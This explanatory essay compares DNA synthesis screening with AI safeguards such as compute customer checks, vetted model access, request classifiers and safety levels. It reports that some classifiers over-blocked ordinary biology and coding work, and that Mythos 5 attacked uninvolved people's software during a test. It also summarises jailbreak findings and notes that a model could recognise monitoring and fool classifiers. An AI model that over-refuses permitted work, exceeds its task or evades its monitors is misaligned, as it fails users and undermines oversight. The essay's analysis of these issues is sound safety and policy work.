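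A match alone doesn't show that an order is dangerous, because people who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests have good reasons to order parts of dangerous viruses, and harmless microbes share many genes with dangerous ones. An expert therefore reviews the order. Under the protocol of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry body, the expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to further checks on the customer, or rejects it (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*).

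The supplier also confirms every buyer's identity, and a buyer who wants a sequence of concern has to show a legitimate need for it. Warning signs include a proposed use that doesn't fit the buyer's job and an unusual method of payment or delivery. If the supplier still has doubts, it can refuse the order and, in the United States, report it to the FBI.

Most of the cost of screening comes from false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders a year, one of them from a would-be attacker, and its software catches that one but also flags 1% of the rest. Its experts must then review about 1,000 harmless orders to find the dangerous one. These numbers are invented, but suppliers have told the US government that expert review makes up a growing share of their costs as DNA itself gets cheaper. A supplier that skips the review can undercut its competitors.

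### Two decades of voluntary practice

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook University built a working poliovirus from its published sequence and mail-order DNA. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning. A few companies were already checking orders, but many weren't. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought a fragment of the smallpox genome, 78 letters out of about 185,000, using an invented company name and the address of a house in London.

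That December a federal advisory board recommended that scientists with government grants buy DNA only from suppliers that screen. The rule that requires this takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years later. Officials at first preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it easily and wouldn't need a new regulator. Epstein and colleagues report that the industry had its own reasons to act, since companies wanted to keep their products away from people who might misuse them and wanted any eventual regulation to be sensible.

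Companies disagreed on how much screening was enough. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed cutting costs by checking orders automatically against a preselected list, with no human review. Critics considered this weaker than what many companies already did, and the two suppliers withdrew the plan within months. One of them, GeneArt, contributed to both of the stricter alternatives that followed. Both suppliers were among the five companies that founded the IGSC that November.

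In its first guidance, in 2010, the government asked suppliers to screen orders of double-stranded DNA for sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins as short as 200 letters. Most suppliers complied voluntarily, according to a 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute. New guidance in 2023 lowered the minimum length to 50 letters, added RNA and single-stranded DNA, and extended the checks to harmful sequences from unregulated organisms.

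The Biden administration then made screening a condition of federal research funding. The requirement was due to take effect on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In the meantime, some academic researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they didn't know which guidelines applied to them.

### The law in late 2026

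On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the replacement, described in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

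The 2024 version of the policy let suppliers vouch for themselves. Under the new policy, NIST will maintain the official list of sequences of concern and test suppliers with realistic attempts to evade their screening. A researcher who buys from an uncertified supplier can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the researcher's whole institution. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly. His comments come from a *Science* article, which 王 (2026) summarises in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

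The policy doesn't cover buyers without federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens is done without federal funding. That figure probably understates the problem, because someone planning an attack doesn't need a federal grant. The policy can still make an attack harder if suppliers that want federal customers screen all their customers, as Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), hopes they will. But nothing requires them to, and NTI points out that a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

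Closing that gap requires a law. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would direct the Commerce Department to regulate the whole American market. Suppliers would face audits, and fines could reach $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for companies, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. A House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026).

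The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act is the weakest of the bills but has advanced furthest. The House passed it in July, according to BillTrack50. It supports voluntary standards, and the House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says it strengthens biosecurity "without regulation". NTI wants Congress to combine the two stronger bills and pass the result early in the next session, which starts in January 2027.

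| Jurisdiction | Measure | Who must screen | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | White House policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Takes effect in stages until October 2027 |
| United States | Cotton–Klobuchar bill | All suppliers to the American market | In a Senate committee |
| European Union | Biotech Act | All companies that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed in December 2025, with adoption expected in 2027 |
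| United Kingdom | Government guidance | Nobody, since compliance is voluntary | Published in October 2024 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | All suppliers | Stalled in parliament |

The European proposal is the strictest of these. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that it would fine companies up to 5% of their worldwide annual revenue and leave enforcement to the member states. British guidance asks suppliers to run much the same checks as the 2023 American guidance and to update customers' details every 18 months, but it has no penalties. New Zealand put its screening rules into a larger bill on genetic technology, which has stalled over a dispute about genetically modified organisms. Hardly anyone objects to the screening rules themselves, so a separate bill might have passed by now.

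### The June 2026 letter

On 3 June 2026 AI executives, biologists and former officials published an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Two think tanks, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter. NSCEB (2026), the US commission on emerging biotechnology, counted 69 signatories. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and the Nobel laureate David Baker, who designs proteins. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) notes that leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA also signed.

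GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) points out that AI systems now outperform PhD virologists on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. The signatories call the evidence on how this affects current threats "genuinely mixed", but see a real possibility that lack of knowledge will stop fewer people from obtaining biological weapons. They also argue that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI, since scientists and governments recognised it decades ago.

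The signatories also want suppliers to record what they sell and to whom, so that investigators can trace a threat that screening missed. They argue that knowing about these records would deter people. This seems likely for someone who hopes to get away with an attack, but less likely for someone who doesn't care about being caught.

The AI executives' support is less impressive than it looks because the rules they asked for would mostly fall on another industry. Screening also helps AI companies, because harmful advice from a chatbot is less dangerous if the recipient can't buy the materials. The DNA makers' signatures are better evidence that the rules are workable, since their companies would have to follow them. Gammack, chief executive of one such company, Ansa Biotechnologies, argues for a mandate in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Still, established suppliers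 already screen, so a mandate would raise their competitors' costs more than their own. Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly written rules could entrench the largest companies.

### How well screening works

In the best-known test of the system, reported in May 2024, Esvelt and two colleagues placed disguised orders for DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 agreed to fill them. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test.

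The two sides disagree about what the suppliers knew. Zakaria and colleagues describe the buyer as a fictitious organisation with no laboratory. The IGSC replied that the suppliers knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at MIT, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. If the suppliers thought they were dealing with MIT, the test is weak evidence of how they would treat a stranger. But if they followed the protocol and still agreed to ship the DNA, the protocol had a gap.

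Screening also varies between suppliers. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies in 2024 and found that suppliers treated every order as suspect until cleared, but differed in how sensitive their software was and how they monitored its performance. In 2025 researchers from Microsoft, DNA suppliers and other organisations showed that AI protein design had exposed gaps in some screening software, and developers updated it in response.

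A government that requires screening needs a way to tell good screening from bad. NIST has spent several years developing benchmarks, including a dataset that researchers used to compare screening tools in 2025. Mehta and Hopkins call the results encouraging and think the methods are now good enough to support a mandate. Without such methods, they warn, screening rules could become "compliance exercises without substantive security value". But the 2025 comparison concerned baseline screening of sequences, and a supplier with excellent software can still fail if its staff approve a suspicious customer. NIST's planned tests of the suppliers themselves should therefore be more informative.

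Coverage may be a bigger problem than accuracy. Of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only 69 can be identified from public information as screening. The real number is certainly higher, since some companies may screen without advertising it. The supplier total also includes resellers and distributors. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio aims for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

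Even that would leave a large gap if refusals had no consequences. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and never make a mistake, while the rest don't screen at all. A buyer who picks one supplier at random has a 20% chance of success. For a buyer who tries three, the chance that at least one doesn't screen is

1 − 0.8^3 ≈ 49%.

If refusals are reported, a buyer's first refusal may bring a visit from the police instead of only a delay. Because a refused buyer can try other suppliers, Monrad and colleagues also want governments and suppliers to avoid revealing which suppliers might let an order through.

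Nobody can say how many attacks screening has prevented, since there is no known case of anyone using mail-order DNA as a weapon. Epstein and colleagues describe the view that screening is largely performative because research institutions already oversee their scientists. Other sceptics argue that building a virus takes practical skill that novices can't get from a published sequence. Zakaria and colleagues cite studies for Britain and the EU in which the benefits of screening exceed the costs. As in any cost-benefit analysis of a catastrophe, those benefits depend on a guess about how likely an attack is, but screening is cheap enough that the likelihood doesn't have to be high to justify it.

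### What screening depends on

Screening works because a dangerous sequence has to become a physical product before it can hurt anyone. People can copy a sequence as easily as any other text, and the sequences of many dangerous viruses are public. To turn one into DNA, most people need a supplier, who can refuse before anything dangerous exists. But screening covers only one route to a pathogen. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without having it made from scratch. She supports screening but calls it one tool among many, and would also spend more on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

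Having few suppliers also helps. There are more than 700, but a regulator can accomplish a good deal through the largest, most of which already screen. Mehta and Hopkins add that nearly all the companies that sell screening as a service are American. A small supplier can hire one of them instead of employing its own experts.

The list of known hazards has caused the most trouble. In 2010 the US National Academies concluded that scientists couldn't predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease, so officials relied on lists of regulated pathogens and toxins. These lists are easy to apply but include many harmless genes and omit dangerous ones from unregulated organisms. The 2023 guidance covered harmful sequences from any organism but noted that a full database of them might not exist yet. The final 2024 rules initially covered only those genes of regulated organisms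 that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that efforts to add more sequences are at an early stage and could quickly fall behind.

A complete list of hazardous sequences would be dangerous, because it would tell an attacker what to look for. SecureDNA, a free screening system that began at MIT, therefore encrypts both the list and the order and compares them in encrypted form. The supplier can check an order without seeing the list, and the customer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets to the people who run the system.

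Finally, a supplier can inspect the whole order. It may not know what a sequence does, but it has every letter, and the same letters always produce the same molecule. Few other businesses know so precisely what they are selling. AI companies that check their customers, for example, are much less sure what a given answer will help somebody do.

### Benchtop machines and foreign suppliers

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so there may be no outside supplier to check the order. The new American policy therefore moves the check into the machine. A certified synthesiser must not run a job unless a verified screening system has authorised it, and it can work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified.

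This is a sensible solution for new machines, but Gronvall notes that it doesn't apply to the many already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old machines but doesn't require them to. Old synthesisers are a little like open-weight AI models, since the maker has limited control over them after release. But a synthesiser needs a steady supply of chemicals, eventually breaks down and can't be downloaded. As early as 2004, the Harvard geneticist George Church suggested licensing both the machines and the chemicals.

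Mandatory screening is harder to apply to foreign suppliers. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) reports that India has the third-largest number of DNA suppliers in the world and no dedicated rules for them. China has no national screening policy either, although BGI and some other large Chinese suppliers have joined the IGSC and say that they screen. Researchers in 15 African countries told the non-profit IBBIS in interviews that the suppliers they used did little or no screening. Zakaria and colleagues attribute such gaps mostly to cost and a lack of clear rules, not to opposition.

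Mehta and Hopkins think American buying power can fill much of this gap. The United States buys 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA, so a foreign supplier that wants American customers would have to meet American standards. They estimate that a full US mandate could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The estimate assumes suppliers would apply the same checks to all their customers, but a company could screen only its American orders unless the law or its certificate prevented this.

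Even a perfect national mandate would protect a country only partly, because an outbreak that starts abroad can still reach it. Zakaria and colleagues therefore recommend getting every supplier to do simple checks before asking any for the most advanced ones. Free software from SecureDNA and IBBIS makes the first step cheap, and an international standard published in 2024 gives governments common requirements to adopt. A supplier could do the minimum and advertise itself as safe, but the minimum would still improve on what many suppliers do now.

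### Why climate policy has no counterpart

Nobody screens petrol buyers for dangerous intentions, because no single purchase matters much to the climate. Burning a 50-litre tank produces about 115 kilograms of carbon dioxide, roughly one 350-billionth of annual global emissions. The Biden administration estimated the damage from a tonne at $190, which makes the damage from one tank about $22. The harm comes from billions of ordinary purchases combined, and a tonne causes the same warming whether it comes from an ambulance or a private jet.

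Almost all of the danger from synthetic DNA comes from a tiny number of orders. Sales could grow tenfold without adding any risk if none of the DNA went to someone who meant to misuse it. A limit on total sales would therefore hold back vaccine research while barely reducing the danger. A tax would also be badly aimed, because an extra $22 an order wouldn't deter a terrorist. Screening each sale wouldn't work for fuel, because nearly every sale is harmless on its own and the climate damage comes from the total.

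Environmental officials sometimes check individual transactions. Customs officers inspect shipments of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but they do this to enforce limits on a country's total trade, and any one shipment would do little harm. Solar geoengineering may be climate policy's closest equivalent to a dangerous DNA order. A single country with a fleet of high-altitude aircraft could try to cool the whole planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, so other governments would have good reason to ask who was buying the aircraft.

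## Screening the customers and requests of AI providers

A DNA supplier knows both who the buyer is and what they ordered, but in AI this information is often split between companies. A cloud company that rents out chips knows who its customer is but usually not what the customer is building. A chatbot developer can read every request but may know little more about the user than an email address. Governments and companies have therefore tried screening sales of computing power, access to models, and individual requests.

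DNA screening depends on a physical product, fairly few suppliers, a partial list of hazards and an order that the supplier can read in full. In AI, computing power comes closest to meeting these conditions, because it also depends on physical equipment that few companies own.

### Renting computing power

The idea of checking cloud customers arose because hackers were renting American servers for their attacks. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. In October 2023 President Biden extended the plan to foreign resellers and added a requirement to report customers who train large AI models, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024).

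In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to follow set procedures for identifying each foreign customer (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). They would also have had to report any deal with a foreigner that could lead to a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. A company couldn't have avoided this duty by not asking, because wilful blindness would have counted as knowledge, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*.

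The proposal was vague about which models it covered, and Commerce left the technical details for later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that the wording could have covered every sufficiently large model. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expected the rule to apply to relatively few providers, mainly the best-known cloud companies. Those companies would have had to judge for themselves whether a customer might be training a covered model.

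Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had made the research case for these checks in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They took the idea from banking, where banks have to verify who their customers are. A government that knew who was renting very large amounts of compute could get early warning of a sudden advance in AI. It could also control access more precisely than by banning chip exports, because a cloud company can limit a customer's use or cut it off at any time, while chips can't easily be recalled once shipped. Egan and Heim wanted a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers, with regular updates to keep them exempt.

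Commerce had not finalised the rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump then revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training, but left in place his own earlier order on identity checks.

The rule that did take effect, on 19 November 2026, concerns where a customer is based. Since 2009 Commerce had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. So a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy an advanced American chip could rent the same chip in another country. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of access. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American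 Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipping chips.

Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of processing performance. An Nvidia H100 chip counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to

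12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

Data centres already over the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Those linked to work as one are counted together, but a customer who rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres would apparently stay below the limit. Training one large model across separate sites is slow and difficult, though, so splitting an order is less attractive for compute than for DNA.

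The rule suits its purpose of keeping computing power from a rival state. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe, because the location of a company's headquarters is weak evidence of what the company intends. For example, the rule would not stop a terrorist in Ohio, but it would count a Chinese hospital group towards the limit.

The 2024 proposal targeted the danger more directly, but it asked cloud companies to do something they may not be able to do. They can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, and perhaps whether the pattern looks like training. They usually can't see the data, which customers have good commercial reasons to keep secret. Even if a provider could read all the data, it would find mostly ordinary text and code, which can be used to train a model that is helpful, good at hacking or, often, both. Cloud companies can therefore screen customers, but they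 have no equivalent of the sequence checks used to screen DNA orders.

### One model, two products

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released a single model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in either field can apply for Mythos 5.2.

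The safeguards on Fable block most biology research and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, including penetration testing, in which a security team tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), the user still gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would at a DNA supplier, which can only fill an order or refuse it.

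In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers of vetting for cybersecurity work. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), sets out the conditions. Defense Access covers work such as responding to break-ins and analysing malicious software, and individual researchers can apply. Red Team Access covers penetration testing and is open only to organisations. The third tier is Specialized Access. At each higher tier, the classifiers block less and Anthropic checks identity and security more strictly. Everyone in the programme must let Anthropic retain their data.

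OpenAI began a comparable scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, companies could request access for whole teams, and invited researchers could use the most permissive models. Both schemes apply stricter checks to more dangerous work, but each company decides for itself whom to trust. A group refused by one company can apply to the other, much as a DNA buyer refused by one supplier can try another.

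Vetted access to a model has one clear advantage over DNA screening, which is that the provider keeps control of the product after approving a customer. A DNA supplier can't monitor how its product is used after delivery, but an AI company runs the model on its own or a partner's servers, so it can review what a customer does and withdraw access the same day. The company can also restrict the task instead of the customer. For example, Pogorelec reports that large business customers outside the verification programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans their code for flaws.

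An AI company knows more about an account than about the person using it, which weakens customer screening. A courier delivers DNA to an address, but an approved AI user can share a login, and a thief can use a stolen one from anywhere. Anthropic seems to take this seriously. By 15 December 2026, its Defense Access customers must switch to a phishing-resistant sign-in method and stop using API keys, which are easily copied passwords that let software use the model directly.

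AI companies may know little about their ordinary users. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier, and barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. An AI company could collect passports, as banks do, but millions of people would then have to identify themselves to ask for help with homework or a medical worry.

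### Reading every request

An AI company that doesn't know who its users are can still screen their requests. Most automated screening is done by classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and estimate whether it is moving toward prohibited content. Developers write rules describing what to allow and what to block, generate many examples of each, and train the classifier on them.

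Running a capable classifier on every exchange is expensive. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cut this cost sharply by screening in two stages. The first stage is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. This stage can be allowed to flag many harmless exchanges, because a flag only sends the exchange to a second, more careful classifier. DNA suppliers screen orders in much the same way, except that a human expert does the second stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) studies a similar arrangement for Google's own models. It measures both false alarms on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and misses on attacks spread over several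 messages.

AI companies can't have a human expert review every request their classifiers stop, so in most cases the software's decision stands. Suppose a provider handles a billion requests a day, an invented but realistic number, and its classifiers stop 0.05% of them, or 500,000. If one reviewer could check 100 a day, the provider would need 5,000 reviewers, each with enough knowledge of virology or computer security to tell a student from an attacker.

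The published figures come mostly from Anthropic. A *jailbreak* is a prompting method that gets around a model's safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most questions in a subject.

| Classifiers | What they block | Share stopped | Universal jailbreaks found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 version | Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.38% of conversations | Four, after 27 hours' work on average |
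| January 2026 version | Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.05% of traffic | None in over 1,700 hours |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Most cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Under 5% of sessions | None in over 1,000 hours, though the UK AISI made progress towards one |

The shares aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers covered far more subjects. The 0.38% is also only about 19 conversations from a sample of 5,000. But the results are encouraging, because the second version stopped fewer people and was harder to defeat.

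Detection is harder to measure than false alarms because nobody can count the dangerous requests that a classifier misses in real use, so developers rely on tests. In automated tests, the 2025 classifiers stopped over 95% of attempted jailbreaks, compared with 14% for the same model without them. Developers also pay people to attack the system through bounty programmes. Cunningham and colleagues report 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts against the older design, and 2 in 226,000 against one that read each answer together with its question. The second rate is about half the first, but with only two breaches the difference could be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

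The June export controls followed a much smaller breach. Amazon researchers had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could do the same. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

A 99% success rate is less reassuring against somebody who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

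1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic expects the few answers that get through to lack the detail an attacker needs. Even so, the calculation shows why a provider has to watch accounts as well as requests. A hundred blocked attempts from one user are much better evidence of bad intent than any single question.

Outsiders have trouble checking how well any of this works. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards diverted every task on one coding benchmark to a weaker model. It also notes that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a test result may soon be out of date. Companies don't share a scale for how bad a jailbreak is, although Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score jailbreaks on how much they add to existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn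 them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. DNA screening is ahead on outside testing, since NIST is due to test suppliers itself.

### No list of dangerous questions

A DNA supplier can check orders against a database, and a long enough piece of the smallpox genome will match no matter who orders it. Requests to an AI provider are harder to screen this way because people can word the same question in thousands of ways, in any language, and the same words can be innocent or dangerous depending on who wrote them.

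Biology shows most clearly why legitimate and dangerous requests are hard to tell apart. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on a toxic part of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) uses both examples to explain why the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked. By August the company had written more detailed rules, and diversions to a weaker model in biology fell by about 85%, mostly for people asking about symptoms or laboratory results. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, because a better classifier doesn't help much in fields where the legitimate and the dangerous request may be word for word the same.

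Fable 5.2 narrowed the blocks again. According to Pogorelec, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic considers the new safeguards as robust as the old ones. If so, Fable 5.1 was blocking many people without providing any extra protection.

Vetted access is a sensible response to requests that nobody can judge from their wording. A classifier blocks every ambiguous request, and people who need the blocked information get access by proving who they are. DNA suppliers settle ambiguous orders in much the same way.

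Harmless tasks can also add up to a harmful one. A large project in biology or hacking consists of many steps, most of which look like ordinary laboratory work or programming. Somebody could spread them over weeks and several accounts, or take the innocent-looking ones to a competitor's model. DNA buyers can split orders too, but long enough pieces remain recognisable and have to be joined in a laboratory, whereas combining answers from AI models takes no equipment.

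Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests. This should catch a careless attacker who uses one account, but it can't catch someone who asks another company for half of the steps unless the companies compare records, which would mean sharing their customers' private conversations. DNA suppliers have the same problem when a customer splits an order between them, but they would only have to share a sequence and a name.

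### When there is no supplier

Screening is least effective for open-weight models, because the developer stops controlling access to them once they are released. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a file of about 1.4 terabytes. Forkast points out that anyone can copy it, quickly remove its safeguards and run it on machines with no internet connection. The developer then has no account to suspend, and the user can switch off any classifier.

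Checks on computing power don't fill the gap. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so K3's weights would fit on about 18 H100s. The American rule applies only above the equivalent of 760 H100s. Customer checks designed for people who train frontier models will miss people who only run one.

How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. In NIST's evaluation, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tracks how far a model gets towards turning a software flaw into a working attack. That was the best result for an open-weight model, though well behind the leading American models. The Decoder reports that the UK AISI estimated open models trail the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, and warned of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

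If that gap holds, vetted access does little more than delay misuse. A hacking capability that a company reserves for approved customers in January may be available in a free, downloadable model by summer. The delay still helps if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. It helps less in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software, and new vaccines and stockpiles take longer than seven months to prepare.

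The developer of an open model can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Unlike a classifier, this safeguard stays with the model when someone downloads it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological threats out of the training data for small open models. The models performed about as well as unfiltered ones on other subjects, and resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material. However, they could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt. Nobody knows whether the result holds for a model capable enough to work out the missing facts. Filtering would probably do less to prevent hacking, which depends less on particular facts than on the general programming and reasoning skills that developers want models to have.

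### Misuse and misbehaviour

Every check described so far is designed to catch people with bad intentions. That is enough for DNA screening, because a strand of DNA does nothing until somebody uses it, but an AI agent can cause harm that its user never asked for. For example, the UK AISI, which would pass any customer check, was the user when Mythos 5 attacked the software of uninvolved people in July 2026.

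Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes, as a separate threat. It considers misalignment less likely to cause catastrophic harm through outside customers' use of a model than through use inside the company. Employees often work with a model before release, and no vetting programme would exclude them.

Some of the technology carries over. Anthropic also uses classifiers to block actions by models working inside the company, and a classifier that recognises an attack on a server may do so whether a person or the model chose the target. But a model trying to fool a classifier might know how classifiers work and recognise when it was being watched, whereas a user has to find the classifier's weaknesses from outside.

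## Safety levels and numerical thresholds

Checks on customers can't prevent harm that begins inside the organisation doing the work. Biologists have the same problem, because an honest scientist can catch a disease from a culture and carry it home. They therefore match the precautions to the organism, whoever is handling it. In 2023 Anthropic adapted that system to AI models, and other developers published schemes of their own. Legislators mostly preferred something easier to measure, the number of operations used in training. The carbon budget in climate policy is the best-known precedent for governing by a single number.

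### Four levels of containment

American biologists classify organisms and laboratories separately. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts organisms into four risk groups by how serious a disease they cause in healthy adults and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. A manual from the NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends a biosafety level for the laboratory, based on the risk group and also on how the organism spreads, how small a dose can infect someone and what the scientists plan to do.

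| Level | Example | Main precautions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Basic hygiene, such as gloves and a sink for washing hands |
| 2 | *Salmonella*, hepatitis B virus | Limited access, and safety cabinets for work that could create splashes or a fine spray |
| 3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Cabinets for all open work, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards |
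| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on the way out, and treatment of all air and waste |

The same pathogen can require different levels depending on the planned work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American laboratories could test patients' swabs at level 2 but needed level 3 to grow the virus. The institution chooses the final level, usually through a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside it. A university therefore classifies its own work, as an AI company does, but it starts from lists that government experts wrote.

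Biosafety levels don't prevent every accident. In 2004 the rules for handling live SARS virus were strict enough, but scientists in Beijing studied the virus in an ordinary laboratory because they believed they had killed it. Some of it was still alive, and nine people caught the disease, one of whom died.

In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) dropped the fixed link between risk groups and laboratory levels from its manual. It now advises laboratories to assess each piece of work separately, partly because fixed levels had led some to build expensive facilities they couldn't maintain.

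### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs) modelled loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which could give some dangerous information but little that a search engine couldn't. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic left the definition of ASL-4 for later. It also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

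Anthropic at first used a single number, the AI Safety Level (ASL), for both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. In October 2024 it separated the two, much as biologists separate risk groups from biosafety levels. It began using "capability thresholds" for what a model could do and kept the ASL for the protection the model needed.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was able to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction, though it hadn't established this. The new protections included classifiers that block dangerous requests and measures to stop anyone stealing the model's weights. One of these measures limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. The weights are a very large file, so a thief would need a long time to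 copy them and somebody would probably notice.

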